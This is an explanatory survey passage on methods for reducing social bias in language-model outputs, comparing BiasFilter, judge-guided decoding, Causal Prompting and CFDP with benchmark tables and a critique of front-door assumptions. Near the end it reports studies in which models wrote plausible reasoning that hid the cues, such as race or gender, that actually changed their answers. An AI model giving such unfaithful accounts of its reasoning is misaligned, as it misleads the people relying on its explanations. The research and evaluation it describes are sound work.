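A filter at the end can't stop an early biased sentence from shaping the rest of the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFilter*, therefore check the text while the model is writing it:

1. Have the model write several candidate continuations.
2. Every few tokens, score each candidate for fairness.
3. Discard the candidates with low scores and continue from the others.
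4. Repeat until the answer is complete.

For the scores, they built a dataset of preferences between fairer and less fair answers and trained an implicit reward model on it. Such a model usually scores a token by comparing two sets of probabilities:

score = β × [log(probability after fairness training) − log(probability before it)]

where β is a constant. This is another subtraction of log-probabilities, but they come from the scoring model. The model that writes the answer can therefore be a closed one.

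Cheng and colleagues tested BiasFilter on seven open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, and on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. They used two benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation, CEB and FairMT. They report that BiasFilter reduced bias across these models and preserved the overall quality of the text.

The computation required grows with the number of candidates. Keeping four throughout a 200-token answer means generating 800 tokens and scoring the candidates. The method can choose only from continuations the model generates, so if 90% of a model's continuations are stereotyped, all four candidates will be stereotyped about 66% of the time.

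### Judging each word

*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, from May 2026, applies a judge to every word. A process reward model is a judge that scores each step of a piece of work instead of only the result. Here the judge is GPT-4o-mini, which gives each proposed word a score for fairness and another for fluency, both from 0 to 1. The paper compares three schemes:

- **Best-of-N:** The model proposes several words, and the program takes the one with the best weighted average of the two scores.
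- **Sequential:** If the fairness score is below 0.8, the judge explains what is wrong and the model tries again, up to five times.
- **Constitutional:** The model checks its own word against eight written principles, such as avoiding stereotypes about gender roles, and revises the word if it breaks one.

The first test used 100 English sentences with a missing word. These are the average fairness scores:

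| Model | No correction | Best-of-N | Sequential | Constitutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Sequential also raised the fluency scores of all four models, and it did best on 100 sentences in Urdu. But the judge that guides the output also grades it, and no human rated the results. Sequential retries a word until the judge scores it at least 0.8 or the attempts run out, so a high average is almost guaranteed.

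With Best-of-N, Llama's fairness and fluency scores both fell below the uncorrected level. The paper attributes this to small models proposing nearly identical words, but choosing among identical words should leave the scores unchanged. If the model's first choice is among the candidates and the judge is consistent, the selected word can't have a lower weighted average than that first choice. So either the first choice was often missing from the candidates, or the judge's scores varied between calls.

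The judge's fairness scores are also questionable. In one prompt, nurses in an operating room all look to the new lead surgeon. The continuation with "him" got a fairness score of 0.30, and the ones with "her" got 1.00, so a model that always made surgeons women would score very well. The continuation with "them", which assumes neither gender, also got 1.00.

In a second test, each model continued each of ten prompts for 20 words. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with the Sequential and Constitutional methods. The small models' fluency dropped sharply, to as low as 0.14 for Llama with Best-of-N, probably because intervening at every word disrupted their sentences.

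To save computation, the program can first ask the model whether a proposed word could reinforce any stereotype, and apply the scheme only if the answer is yes. These are the average numbers of calls per word for GPT-4o-mini:

| Scheme | Calls to the model | Calls to the judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-N | 3.00 | 1.65 | 4.65 |
| Sequential | 1.08 | 1.15 | 2.23 |
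| Constitutional | 2.65 | 1.40 | 4.05 |
| Best-of-N with the extra question | 2.39 | 0.19 | 2.58 |
| Sequential with the extra question | 2.21 | 0.51 | 2.72 |

The extra question reduces the computation Best-of-N needs but increases it for Sequential, which already stops after one call to the judge for most words. The effect also depends on how often the model outputs "yes". GPT-4o-mini did so for 13% of words and Gemma for 95.5%, so the question saved almost no computation for Gemma.

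Even 2.23 calls per word mean a long wait, because each word has to be chosen before the next. If a call takes half a second, a 200-word answer takes nearly four minutes. With access to the model's probabilities, Best-of-N could get its candidates from a single run, but the judge would still have to score them.

### Front-door adjustment

The next group of methods works on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The methods take their justification from front-door adjustment, a way to estimate a causal effect without a record of the confounder, which back-door adjustment requires. It uses a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. Here the question Q leads to written reasoning R, which leads to the answer A. An unobserved confounder U, standing for biases from the training text, affects the question and the answer:

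Q → R → A, with U → Q and U → A

The front-door formula is

P(A | do(Q = q)) = [sum of P(r | q) × S(A, r) over all lines of reasoning r]

S(A, r) = [sum of P(A | r, q′) × P(q′) over all questions q′]

The term P(r | q) is the probability that this question leads to a given line of reasoning. S(A, r) is the probability that this reasoning leads to the answer, averaged over all questions instead of just the one at hand. The formula is valid under three conditions:

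1. The question affects the answer only through the reasoning.
2. No hidden factor affects both the question and the reasoning.
3. No hidden factor affects both the reasoning and the answer, except along paths that the question blocks.

Suppose a model decides on loans, half the applicants are women, and its reasoning concerns either income or family plans:

| Applicant | Share of reasoning about income | "Yes" after income | "Yes" after family plans |
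|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Man | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without adjustment, a woman gets "yes" with probability 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54, and a man with probability 0.77. Averaged over the applicants, reasoning about income leads to "yes" with probability 0.75, and reasoning about family plans with probability 0.40. The adjusted probability is therefore 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.61 for a woman and 0.715 for a man.

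The gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.105. The rest remains because the model brings up family plans four times as often for women. Front-door adjustment removes bias that bypasses the reasoning, but it keeps stereotypes that appear in the reasoning because the formula treats them as genuine effects of the question.

### From the formula to a prompt

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, which first appeared in 2024, turned the formula into a procedure that needs only text:

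1. Put a few solved examples in front of the question, and have the model write its reasoning several times.
2. Sort these texts into groups by similarity, and take the most central text from each group. The group's share of all the texts is the estimate of P(r | q).
3. For each central text, find solved examples with similar but faulty reasoning. Put them in a new prompt, with both the faulty and the corrected reasoning, and have the model improve its reasoning and answer several times.
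4. Add up the votes for each answer, weighted by the size of the group.

In the third step, the program replaces the average over all questions, which would not fit in a prompt, with the examples most likely to improve the reasoning. This may help the model, but a few selected examples are not an average, so the result only loosely estimates the formula.

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and GPT-3.5 on seven datasets for maths, multi-step questions and language understanding. None was about social bias. The paper uses "bias" to mean any misleading association, such as a model giving too much weight to an irrelevant phrase. On grade-school maths, LLaMA3's accuracy was 82.4% with a simple majority vote over several lines of reasoning and 88.0% with their method. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 85.4% in the same comparison.

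To save computation, they apply the adjustment only when the most common first-round answer wins less than a threshold share of the votes. They report results for the best threshold on each dataset, which ranged from 0.1 to 1. Such a threshold would be risky for social bias. If it were 0.6 and nine of ten first-round answers followed a stereotype, the program would accept the stereotyped answer without adjustment. But adjusting every case noticeably lowered LLaMA3's accuracy on the language tasks, where the contrasting examples could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

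*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, January 2026), a successor, replaces full reasoning with short sketches. For each question, the model writes nine sketches. The program sorts them into four groups and requests three answers for each group, for a total of 21 outputs. A classifier chooses between the formula above and a conditional version for tasks that come with documents.

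On the same maths test, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 79.7% with this method and 69.7% with Causal Prompting, but GPT-3.5 did better with Causal Prompting, scoring 84.2% rather than 81.5%. The comparison depends on the set-up. With step-by-step reasoning alone, LLaMA-3.1 scored only 38.1%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured 74.1% for LLaMA3. Again, none of the datasets was about social bias.

In the conditional version, Li and colleagues drop the average over questions because the question is fixed. This leaves the probability of each line of reasoning times the probability of the answer given that reasoning and the question. Summed over all lines of reasoning, these products equal the ordinary probability of the answer, so in the loan example the method would give the woman 0.54 again. Since no adjustment remains, any improvement must come from the examples in the prompt and the sampling.

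### CFDP on tests of social bias

Yang, Xu and colleagues (SIGIR 2026) applied the same procedure to social bias in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*. Their method is called Causal Front-Door Prompting (CFDP). In one BBQ question, a retiree and a high schooler talk about risky behaviour, and the model has to say who is a risk-taker, although the text gives no evidence about either. Six of the model's ten first-round answers named the high schooler, three said the question couldn't be answered and one named the retiree, so a majority vote would have followed the stereotype.

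The second round gave these results:

| Group of reasoning | Weight | "Can't answer" | "The high schooler" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct evidence about either person | 0.4 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Young people take more risks | 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Age guarantees nothing | 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

"Can't answer" wins with 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, against 0.2 for the high schooler. The weights made little difference here, since "can't answer" won in every group. The change came from the second-round prompts, which included examples of corrected reasoning. The paper's pseudocode uses a different formula, which multiplies by each answer's share of the first-round votes instead of by the group sizes.

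Yang and colleagues tested 200 questions in most BBQ categories. The table gives accuracy on the questions about age, with the bias score for questions without enough information in brackets:

| Model | Plain question | Majority vote over reasoning | Request to avoid bias | CFDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 66.5% (0.29) | 63.0% (0.45) | 94.5% (0.00) | 99.5% (0.00) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 83.0% (0.33) | 99.0% (0.00) | 97.0% (0.00) | 99.5% (0.00) |
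| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% (0.00) | 98.5% (0.00) | 94.5% (0.00) | 99.0% (0.00) |
| GPT-4o | 65.5% (0.28) | 50.5% (0.74) | 60.0% (0.37) | 99.0% (0.00) |

The gain for GPT-4o (GPT-4o-mini in the paper's text) is striking, particularly because majority voting made its bias much worse. Age is one of the categories where CFDP helped most. On questions about sexual orientation, Qwen's accuracy fell from 91.9% with the plain question to 88.8%.

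CFDP had an advantage over the other prompts because its solved examples came from BBQ, the same benchmark used to test it. Many BBQ questions share templates, and two of the examples in the paper are about who receives government benefits. A model that reads such solved questions may learn when "unknown" is the correct answer on BBQ without becoming less biased elsewhere. A fairer baseline would put the same examples in an ordinary prompt, with no groups or weights.

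On StereoSet, CFDP had the best combined score for all four models. On items with a missing word, it raised GPT-4o's score from 71.3 to 90.0. The score improved because GPT-4o moved closer to an even split between stereotypes and their opposites, but this meant choosing the stereotype more often, 45% of the time instead of 36%.

CFDP generates 25 outputs per question when it uses ten first-round texts and five answers for each of three groups. Generating more outputs, up to 65 per question, hardly changed the results on three BBQ categories.

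### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

The first front-door condition requires the question to affect the answer only through the written reasoning. A language model doesn't meet this condition, because both the question and the reasoning are in its input when it writes the answer. A word in the question, such as "Maria", can therefore affect the answer directly.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Li and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and others in which subtle cues in a prompt lowered accuracy by up to 36%, while the models wrote plausible reasoning for their wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues cite further studies in which the answer didn't follow from the reasoning. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations also left out the race or gender that had changed its decisions.

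The second condition, that no hidden factor affects both the question and the reasoning, conflicts with CFDP's own examples. In one, the model must say which of two receptionists stole something, and a line of reasoning openly cites a racist stereotype to accuse the Black receptionist. If U stands for bias from the training text, it must affect both the reasoning and the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may introduce new bias, and that separate hidden factors could affect each step. They leave these out because the resulting graph would be very hard to handle.

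Li and colleagues defend their assumption of a single hidden confounder by noting that earlier work made it too and that it keeps the analysis tractable. They also found that models often began reasoning correctly and failed only at the last step, and they take this as a sign of one dominant confounder between question and answer. They add that sampling diverse sketches and choosing suitable examples should deal with bias in the reasoning.

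Which parts of the process a confounder affects matters more than the number of confounders, because one variable can represent many factors. A failure at the last step could also mean that the question directly influences the answer, which would violate the first condition.

Another problem with the graph is that U affects the question, even though the training text doesn't determine what a user types. Yang and colleagues themselves treat supplying a prompt as fixing the value of Q. That is already an intervention, like editing a prompt, so no confounding remains to adjust for.

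A tester can check the first condition by taking the reasoning that the model wrote for Maria, removing her name and pronouns, and putting it into two prompts that differ only in whether the applicant is Maria or Mario. If the answers differ, the question affects them other than through the reasoning. The front-door formula is not a convincing explanation of CFDP's benchmark scores, although none of this makes the scores wrong.

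### Comparing the methods

| | Filter on finished text | Scoring during generation | Causal prompting | Comparing prompts during decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Finished text | Partial text that the model can continue | Finished text, plus solved examples | Probabilities of all tokens, or of a few for one-word decisions |
| Extra cost | One check per answer | Several candidates, or one or more extra calls per word | About 20 to 25 outputs per question | At least one more run per token |
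| Delay | The user waits for the whole answer and the check | Grows with every round of scoring | Two rounds, each of which can run in parallel | About 10% in COFT's tests, with spare capacity |
| Can catch | Insults, and stereotypes that the judge recognises | The same, before they shape the rest of the text | Faulty reasoning similar to the examples | The influence of a known detail, including unequal treatment |
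| Likely to miss | Unequal treatment, and biases that the judge shares | The same | Influence that the reasoning doesn't mention | Bias with no removable detail in the prompt |

A program can combine these methods. A toxicity filter is still useful after correcting toward a neutral prompt, because the correction does not suppress an insult that is equally likely under both prompts.
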